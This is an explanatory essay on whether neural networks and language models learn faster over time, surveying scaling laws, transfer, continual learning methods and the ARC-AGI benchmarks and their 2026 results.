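Machines can learn abstract patterns, which is all the premise requires. The best evidence is the modular addition method that Nanda and colleagues read from a network's weights, and the experiments in which Yang and colleagues changed Llama3-70B's answers by changing its abstract roles. But a model can perform well without finding the general pattern, as the orbit network did.

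Current models appear to use both general methods and narrower rules. Newer models no longer have GPT-3's trouble with chickens, but GPT-5.2's sensitivity to symbols and Qwen3.5-27B's uneven results suggest that they still use some narrow rules. The stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.2 may rely less on such rules, but higher scores alone can't show that they do.

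## Does a neural network learn faster or slower as its training goes on?

General patterns that a network learns early in its training should make later material easier to learn, but whether they do depends on what comes later. Within a single training run, a network's error falls more and more slowly. When a trained network starts on a new task, it usually needs much less data than an untrained one. But a network trained on hundreds or thousands of tasks in sequence can end up learning worse than it did at the beginning.

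### A single training run

Developers track a language model's progress with a measure of error called loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly, as a power law, when developers add weights, data or computation. Under a power law, each doubling of the data, for example, lowers the loss by the same percentage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, gives their exponent for data as about 0.095, which means a drop of only about 6 per cent per doubling.

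Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that separates the sources of error:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is a floor that even a perfect model could not get below, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The middle term is the error due to the network's limited size, and the last term is the error due to limited data. The last term shrinks like this:

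| Training data (tokens) | Error due to limited data |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.24 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 |
| 141 billion | 0.31 |
| 1.7 trillion | 0.16 |

The network needs about 12 times as much data each time it halves this error. In the table, the first halving takes 11 billion extra tokens, the next about 130 billion, and the last about 1.5 trillion. So the loss falls less and less per new token.

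The exponent of 0.28 may be a little too low. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit and got different estimates, including an exponent that Liu and Gore put at 0.37 in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) got 0.35 on another collection of text. Liu and Gore argue that the true exponent is one third, which would mean that each halving takes eight times as much data. Kaplan's much lower figure is not directly comparable because that formula had no floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows with another family of models that leaving out the floor can change an exponent almost twofold.

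All these estimates show progress slowing, but they are less reliable as forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the small and larger runs grew.

Hoffmann's formula compares the final results of separate runs, but Liu and Gore also found the slowdown within individual runs. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the loss that more training could remove was inversely proportional to the cube root of training time (adjusted for the size of the training steps). Halving that loss therefore took eight times as much training.

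Researchers disagree about why progress slows. The usual explanation is that a network learns common patterns first, so the remaining patterns are increasingly rare. Liu and Gore instead attribute the slowdown to softmax, the calculation that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the network becomes more confident in its predictions, softmax weakens the signal it learns from. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

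If loss falls more slowly because the remaining patterns are rarer, the network could still be getting better at learning each one. The species-naming program would face a similar problem if its photographs showed ever rarer species. If softmax is the cause, the training method becomes less effective, and progress would slow even if plenty of common patterns remained. With either explanation, whatever the network gains from its early patterns is too small to offset the slowdown.

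Liu and Gore also think that better designs and better data usually don't change the exponent but do change the coefficient, the number that corresponds to 410.7 in Hoffmann's formula. Under their cube-root law, a model with half the coefficient would need only an eighth as much data to reach a given error. Developers could therefore make each generation of models learn faster than the last, although each model's learning would still slow down during its own training.

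### Is error the right thing to measure?

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay, points out that even GPT-2, a small early model, seems to predict the next token better than people do, yet is far worse than people at most useful tasks. One possible reason is that some tokens matter much more than others. In a detective story, the murderer's name is a tiny part of the text, but a reader who can predict it has understood the plot.

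Small falls in error can also bring new abilities, because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish correctly about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found a similar relationship between computation and test scores. In its formula, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls towards a floor as a power law in computation. When a model had about a hundred attempts at each problem, the floor was effectively zero. The success rate then rises to its square root each time computation grows by a certain factor. A model that starts at 1 per cent would go to 10, then 32, 56 and 75 per cent. The score alone would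 look like a sudden breakthrough followed by a plateau, although its negative logarithm halves at every step.

A slowing loss curve doesn't show that a model's skills are improving more slowly, but neither does a burst of new skills show that the model has become a faster learner. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they reach a given loss with fewer tokens. This is better evidence about learning speed, but it compares different networks and doesn't show any one network speeding up.

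### A new task after pretraining

Pretraining can greatly reduce the amount of data a network needs for a later task. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) compared transformers trained only on Python, a programming language, with transformers pretrained on English text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on Python. They estimated how much more Python each pretrained network would have needed to do equally well without pretraining. For a network with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the estimate was about 1,000 times that amount.

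When Python was scarce, one formula fitted the results well:

extra data = k × F^0.18 × N^0.38

The amount of extra data that pretraining is equivalent to depends on the amount of Python used in fine-tuning (F), the number of weights (N), and a constant that depends on the pretraining (k). With ten times as much Python, pretraining is equivalent to only 1.5 times as much extra data, so its benefit shrinks relative to the real data. The lead of Thrun's and Finn's learners shrank in a similar way.

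A larger network benefits more from the same pretraining. Having ten times as many weights multiplies the extra data that pretraining is worth by about 2.4, roughly as much as having a hundred times as much Python would. Without pretraining, larger networks eventually stopped improving on a small set of Python because they had too little to learn from, while pretrained networks kept improving with size.

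The networks might have learned some Python from stray code in the English text. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added 0.3 per cent Python to the pretraining data, an amount that could have explained the whole benefit if the text had already contained that much. In that case, the addition would have doubled the Python and should have doubled the benefit. The benefit rose 4.5 times instead, so most of the original benefit must have come from English.

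This is strong evidence that earlier learning can speed up later learning, even when the two kinds of data differ considerably. But Python programs contain English words and comments, and Python was the only target that Hernandez and colleagues tested. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) fitted a similar law to a wider range of data and found that the value of pretraining varied greatly between targets. Where pretraining had little value, developers would do better to collect more data for the new task.

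Pretraining can even do harm when there is plenty of Python code to train on. In that case, small pretrained networks did worse than networks trained only on Python, and they could not catch up even with many times more data than a network of that size would normally need. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the pretrained weights seemed to have reached a state from which the network could no longer learn new information well. They did not find out whether large networks also ossify, or whether different training settings would prevent it.

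The transfer law also covers only one step, from pretraining to a single new task, so it is evidence that pretraining makes learning faster but not that learning keeps getting faster.

### Why do models need so much more data than children?

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Even a child who hears 30,000 words a day will have heard only about 110 million by the age of ten. Because some words split into several tokens, Chinchilla's training text had fewer than 1.4 trillion words, but still roughly 10,000 times as many as that child heard.

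*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers several possible explanations and finds none adequate. One is that children also see, hear and touch the world, but much of what they sense is repetitive, and people who are deaf or blind often have normal reasoning ability. Another is that children can choose what to learn about, but they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. A third is that brains have a much better learning rule than neural networks, but rules modelled on biology work no better than the standard one. The essay suggests instead that a brain is an enormous network that makes unusually large adjustments as it learns from a small but varied set of experiences. Its author thinks this idea is unlikely to be right.

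The comparison is also uneven, because evolution had already shaped the child's brain. The essay points out that networks seem roughly as efficient as people when both learn something narrow from a little data, as networks do during in-context learning. In terms of Baxter's formula, models may therefore use most of their data to learn *b*, the knowledge that many tasks share, and comparatively little to learn *a*, the knowledge specific to each new task.

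If so, machines may have a lot of room to improve. A child can build up general knowledge from far less language than today's models use, so nothing seems to rule out a machine that does the same. But we can't infer from this how to build such a machine, or whether today's methods will lead to one.

Developers have a practical reason to try, because text is running out. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that the leading models will have trained on all public human-written text by 2028. One way to get more from the same text is to have a model rephrase it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of web text and rephrased text in about 700 training runs. A mixture with one third high-quality rephrased text had the lowest projected floor, lower than web text alone. The floor is an extrapolation, though,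 and a fair count of the data would have to include the large amount of other text that the rephrasing model had already learned from.

Liu and Gore are less worried about the shortage because they think pretraining is limited mainly by the number of training steps. A network could therefore keep improving by training on the same data again, if the data were good and varied enough. This would reduce the need for new text but not for computation. Their formula implies that halving the loss above the floor takes 64 times as much computation when the network's size and the amount of data are optimally balanced.

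### Many tasks in a row

A network that trains on new material often loses what it knew before. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the network using the same weights for everything. A change that improves the network's answers about chemistry may therefore worsen its answers about history.

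Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, but the stock of old examples grows with the network's experience. They can also limit how much the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks change. Or they can add a few new weights for each task, although a small addition can't hold much new knowledge. Dohare and colleagues note in the study below that developers who want to add a large amount of new data usually discard the old network and train a new one on all the data, old and new.

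Forgetting hinders acceleration, because a network can't use a pattern it has lost to learn anything else. A network may also lose its plasticity, or ability to learn new things, which threatens acceleration more directly. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this loss with a very long series of tasks. In each task, a network had to learn to tell apart two kinds of object from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For example, it had to tell cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The 1,000 kinds chosen can form about half a million pairs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones.

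Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, and each task got the same amount of training, so the accuracy on each new task directly measured how well the network could still learn. On early tasks, networks got up to 88 per cent of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as badly as a linear network, a much simpler design with no intermediate layers, and some did worse.

A well-tuned network typically improved over the first tasks before it declined, so a short experiment would have been misleading. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which a more modern network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. The researchers kept all the earlier pictures in the training data, so forgetting did not cause the later decline. At first, this network was more accurate than a new one trained from scratch on the same pictures. After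 about 40 kinds it started to lose plasticity, and by the end it was 5 per cent less accurate than the new network.

A network can lose plasticity even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant learning to walk improved for about three million steps and then got much worse. By 20 million steps, it was failing every time.

Dohare and colleagues examined the networks to find the cause. Many of the units (artificial neurons) had become almost permanently inactive, others had become too similar to one another, and the weights had grown large. A new network has small, random weights, which give it many different starting points for useful features, but it gradually loses this variety during ordinary training.

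Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring it. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each weight should change. The new method adds a running score for each unit, based on how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer. Every so often, the method picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does, and protects the unit from another reset until it has had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the method replaced only about one of the 512 units in the network's last layer every 200 updates.

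With continual backpropagation, the image networks kept their plasticity for as long as the researchers tested them. Networks trained with a simpler method, weight decay, kept getting better at learning new pairs of objects for at least 5,000 tasks. This is good evidence that one network can learn faster over a very long series of tasks, since the difficulty and the amount of training stayed the same. But the tasks were all of one kind, and accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. The method also had no way to use faster learning to speed up learning further.

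These results may not apply fully to large language models. Dohare and colleagues used much smaller networks because a systematic study of language models would have cost too much. In another of their tests, small networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some. Keeping a network plastic also does not stop it from forgetting. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) treats continual backpropagation as favouring new learning over retaining old knowledge, and measures the two separately.

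### Updating language models without spoiling them

Most recent work on updating language models has focused on forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's in-context learning to guide changes to its weights. Suppose a model must learn to send requests to a weather service in the right format. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a user's question and a worked example. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes an answer. Training adjusts the student's weights so that, at each token of its own answer, its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

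The teacher is usually good because seeing a worked example helps the model. On one test of using software tools, the model got 42 per cent right without examples and 100 per cent with them. The teacher's answers also stay fairly close to what the model would have written without an example, so the student can learn from them without changing much else. When one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, it kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, its earlier skills quickly got worse.

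Self-distillation also helped a model learn new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining, the model answered 89 per cent of questions completely correctly, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended only indirectly on those facts, it scored 98 per cent, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But self-distillation takes about two and a half times as much computation, and the model still forgets some of what it learned earlier.

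So far, self-distillation has mainly stopped new learning from damaging old skills. The experiment with three skills was too short to reveal a trend in learning speed. But the method seems to work better in larger models. A model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, because it was too poor at in-context learning to be a good teacher. Self-distillation beat fine-tuning by four points in a model with seven billion weights and by seven points in one with 14 billion. If updates to the weights also made a model better at in-context learning, each round of training would start with a better teacher. Compounding requires this kind of feedback, but nobody has shown it yet.

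Zweiger and colleagues trained a model to improve its own training material. In the inner loop of their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications as notes, and trains on those notes. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. The outer loop rewards the model for notes that led to better answers, so it learns to write notes that it can learn from.

After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on its own notes raised this to 39.7 per cent before the outer loop began, and to 47.0 per cent after two rounds of the loop. The second score was slightly better than the result of training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In another test, the model chose its own training settings for a few ARC puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent, but the test used only eight puzzles,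 and the researchers had picked ones they knew this kind of training could solve.

SEAL therefore does speed up learning, since the model learns more from the same passage after the outer loop than before it. The improved model also writes the notes for the next round, so one gain can help to produce another. But further rounds brought diminishing returns. Zweiger and colleagues think this is because the model soon settled on one effective style, breaking a passage into simple facts. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) adds that SEAL can change its training data and settings, but not the rule that decides how they change the weights. SEAL also had no protection against forgetting, so its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse as it learned new ones.

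Lin and colleagues reduce forgetting by changing very few weights at a time. They replace one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, and the model uses only a few of them for any token. To teach the model a new fact, they update only the slots it uses heavily for that fact but seldom for ordinary text, typically 500 of them, so slots that help with grammar everywhere stay unchanged.

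They tested this by teaching a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and measuring how well it still answered other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 71 per cent with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) later added such memories to models that had already finished pretraining, again with little forgetting. These results are impressive, but they concern only what a model retains. Storing new facts in separate slots helps protect what the model already knows, but the method has no mechanism for making later facts easier to learn than earlier ones.

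Test-time training updates a model's weights while it is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens of a text. To retain anything earlier, it trains on the text as it reads, adjusting some of its weights after every 1,000 tokens. Its starting weights come from meta-learning, with an outer loop like MAML's. In a small trial, training while reading barely helped a network whose starting weights came from ordinary training, but a network with meta-learned starting weights did almost as well as one that could look back over the whole text.

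A model with three billion weights that used the method predicted slightly better than a standard transformer on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and at the longest length it ran 2.7 times as fast. It retains the gist of a text better than the details. When the researchers hid a passcode in a text of 128,000 tokens, the standard model found it 99 per cent of the time and the new one 6 per cent.

The outer loop trains this model to learn faster before anyone uses it, but its learning doesn't speed up afterwards. Its advantage over the standard transformer came mostly from the early part of each text and was small by the end. The changed weights are also reset for each new document, so nothing it learns from one document helps with the next.

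### Should a model ever stop learning?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the study by Dohare and colleagues, thinks that freezing a model's weights is a basic mistake. He says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that people should not need the term "continual learning", because all natural learning is continual. Sutton and his former student Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience.

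Sutton and Javed's main argument is what they call the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or any simulation of it, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation. An approximation that works well in one place or year may work badly in another, so the agent has to keep correcting it. Training a model more thoroughly in advance would not remove this need, because no model can hold everything it might need to know. For similar reasons, they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

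The hypothesis is plausible, and it identifies a real weakness of frozen models. But a frozen model can still adapt by using its current input or notes from earlier tasks, and developers can replace it with a newer one. Sutton and Javed would have to show that constant updating works better than these alternatives. The results with rephrased text and with SEAL are also evidence that synthetic data can help, at least when a model makes it from real text.

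Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments show only that the method preserves the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem. A complete cure may be impossible if the big world hypothesis is right, because an agent that lives in a world far too big to store has to discard something. The best it can do is discard what it is least likely to need.

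Even if Sutton and Javed are right, constant updating would not necessarily make an agent learn faster and faster. The agent could spend all its effort keeping up with a changing world and learn at the same rate in its tenth year as in its first.

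## How quickly do current models work out something new?

A model with frozen weights has to work out anything new from its current input and whatever notes it can keep. The best-known measurements of how quickly models do this come from puzzles and games based on a definition of intelligence that Chollet proposed in 2019.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any skill with enough practice data or hand-written rules. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form:

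intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far the task goes beyond what the system encountered during practice. Prior knowledge and experience count only if they are relevant to the task. The full formula defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so the formula is mainly useful as a guide to designing tests.

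Suppose three learners reach the same skill at the same game. The first starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge and needs 30 more from play, for a total of 40. The second starts with 10 and needs 70, and the third starts with 75 and needs 5, for a total of 80 each. The third learns the game fastest, but by Chollet's measure it is only as intelligent as the second and half as intelligent as the first.

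The argument for compounding depends only on how fast a machine learns. A machine that learned quickly because it had stored a vast number of useful patterns would fit the argument, although those patterns would lower its score under Chollet's formula.

### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet's ARC puzzles try to compare how efficiently solvers learn by keeping their prior knowledge and experience equal. Each puzzle has its own rule and gives only a few examples, so all solvers get the same small amount of experience. The rules require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist. If prior knowledge and experience are equal, whoever solves more puzzles learns more efficiently.

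The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, takes people about 30 seconds per puzzle, but language models did poorly on it for years. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet says that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes because they combine several steps of reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. By July 2026, an Anthropic model had reached 97.5 per cent on the first set and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.

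By then, however, solvers probably no longer had equal experience. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' usual colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the instructions mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much it helped.

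### Games without instructions

The foundation's answer was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that it launched in March 2026. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, but isn't told what these do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a game whose later levels introduce controls that change several tiles at once. *Memento 3* (2026) describes another in which fog on the last level hides everything outside the player's immediate surroundings.

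The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers tried to make the games differ from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs put together. Only very general patterns should therefore carry over from one game to the next, which makes the test relevant to the premise that faster learning extends to unfamiliar tasks. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private.

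The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. Thinking costs nothing. For each level that a machine completes,

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1 per cent. A machine that takes 20 actions gets 25 per cent. In official tests of leading models, the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so the slower machine would get nothing for the level.

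Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A machine that matches the human figure on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last would score (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0) / 15, or about 32 per cent, despite completing four of the five levels.

The human figure originally came from the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize found that luck could affect this figure too much, because in at least one game a single early choice could rule out the shortest solution. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that one weak level would matter less. The total still can't exceed 100 per cent. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so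 they can't explain what happened later in the year.

The median covers only people who completed the level. In 342 attempts at the 25 public games, people finished the whole game 145 times. When the foundation says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two people finished each one. A machine that matches the human median on every level therefore does much better than a typical person.

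### The scores of 2026

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models on ARC-AGI-3, with 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two slightly newer models, which did no better. The models often noticed what a control did but failed to turn this into a rule about the game. They also showed negative transfer from pretraining, mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasting actions testing the wrong ideas.

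Scores then rose very quickly. They depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. Current models reason privately before they reply. The foundation's standard harness keeps each visible reply, in which a model can leave itself notes, but discards the private reasoning after each action. A second type, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, keeps the reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

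| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when its reasoning was kept and its effort was set to the maximum, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On average it used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more actions than people, even on games the machines could solve.

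This is strong evidence that a current model can learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than most people need. It doesn't show that Astra learns twice as fast, because the count includes actions used to carry out a plan as well as those used to find out the rules. A person who understands a maze perfectly may still take a longer route through it than a machine that plans precisely. Some of Astra's lead could therefore come from better planning.

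### A private shorthand

Astra wrote unusually compact notes in a shorthand that it made up as it played. The notes recorded where things were, how those things affected one another and which actions to take in what order. In one game, Astra identified mechanisms by their colour numbers, so "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism, pull in the colour-10 one, then shorten the first again. In another game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gave the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction.

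The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July, and had worked out equations for reflections by itself. Such notation reduces thousands of cells to the few quantities that matter, so a plan takes a line instead of a page. This helps under the standard harness, where notes are the main thing a model can carry forward. The notes also suggest that the models represent a game as objects and rules. They are weaker evidence of how the models choose their actions, since a model's written explanation may not match how it actually chose.

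When the foundation let Astra write and run programs, Astra built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. The people tested had no such tools, so the foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

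OpenAI started the dispute in July when it argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness had deleted information GPT-5.6 Sol needed. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games.

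Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, nobody developed them for the test, and testers state the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. It still defends the standard harness as a common basis for comparing companies, and argues that a truly general system should succeed with notes alone.

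Harnesses that people design for these games can contain human insight into how to win. One harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and plan with it. They reached 99 per cent in July without changing any weights. But they used the public games, which are easier, and they ran a second model on games with low scores and kept the better result.

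The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. With its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9 per cent on harder private ones. Astra was also far ahead of Sol on the standard harness. Both the model and its memory matter, and a test of learning speed can reasonably let the learner remember, since a person who lost every thought after each move would also learn slowly.

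Memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning effort did. It scored 96.7 per cent with the provider adapter and no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and maximum effort. A model set to no reasoning effort should have little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain may come from how the adapter manages the rest of the conversation.

The better memory also made the test cheaper. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the run that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,098. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra thus needed less experience than most people but far more money, and a score that counts only actions does not include that cost.

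### The competition results of December

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware and winners must publish their methods. On 4 December 2026 it announced that four teams had passed 85 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest and its grand prize with 91.25 per cent, up from the previous year's 24.03 (Faisal, 2026; EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, but that contest's grand prize remains unclaimed.

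*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading system that scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with only one graphics card and nine hours. The system used an openly available model and did not update the model's weights in response to the test games. In each game, an agent tried short batches of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and the programs it could reuse. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive alone.

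These scores show that this kind of quick learning doesn't require the largest commercial models. They are weaker evidence of general learning ability than Astra's, because the teams spent months building systems for this particular test.

### Would the speed carry over to other things?

The games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a single try can settle a question. In most work, a new approach may fail with one customer and succeed with the next, so it takes many attempts to tell a rule from luck. The foundation itself says that the games lack the complexity of the real world and that Astra's success does not make it a general intelligence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work met the group's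 standard for employees. That test measured skill more than learning speed, but its results are a reason not to assume that success in the games extends to a job.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The private games, which the foundation deliberately made unlike the public ones, guard against memorised solutions but not against general practice at exploring strange grids. Outsiders can't inspect what a commercial model was trained on. Such practice belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula, so it would make Astra less intelligent than its score implies.

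Practice on similar games would weaken the argument about learning speed less, because a model that practised on thousands of games and then learned a different one quickly would be a successful case of meta-learning. The main question would be how far that speed extends, since a model trained on grid games might be no quicker at learning to use a new machine tool or understand a new area of law.

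### From one level to the next

Each game is a short series of related tasks, so it could show whether a model gets faster as it plays. Early in 2026, winning one level could even make a model do worse on the next. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

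In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) read every file an agent wrote to see what it carried from one level to the next. The agent had a frozen model, a full log of its moves, and a folder for notes and programs. Over seven runs with three different models, it abandoned 74 per cent of the programs it had written before a change of level. One program used another in 630 cases, but only 33 of these linked a program from one level to a program from a later level. When the agent rewrote a program for a new level, though, it tended to keep the general rules of the game and replace the details specific to one level's layout.

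The agent's worst mistakes came from failing to separate details that could change from the general rule. In one game, the player has to bring two markers together, and the direction needed to do this reverses on the fifth level and again on the sixth. In three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into the fifth level. In two of those runs, it then rewrote its program to make the direction a variable set on each level, and it found the right direction on the sixth level within a few actions. In the third, it only corrected the value and was wrong again on the sixth level. In the two successful runs, learning the more abstract fact that the direction can change saved the agent effort one level later.

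That is a clear example of learning to learn, but only on one feature of one game. To find a trend, an experimenter would have to track the ratio of machine to human actions from the first level to the last, because later levels are harder and raw counts would mislead. Even the ratio would only compare the machine's progress with that of people, who also learn as they play. Neither ARC Prize's analysis of Astra nor Wu and colleagues' study reports how the ratio changes, so it is not yet clear whether models speed up within these games.

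### Faster learners from one model to the next

The rise from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent on the standard harness is good evidence that newer models learn unfamiliar games faster, even allowing for better planning and possible practice. The size of the rise is harder to interpret, because the score squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. If a model completed every level at a constant ratio, a score of 7.8 per cent would mean it took 3.6 times as many actions as the human figure, and 62.7 per cent only 1.3 times as many. Real scores also include levels that a model failed, so a small improvement in understanding can raise the score sharply if it lets the model finish a game. Once a model scores 100 per cent, the test cannot detect further gains. The foundation plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

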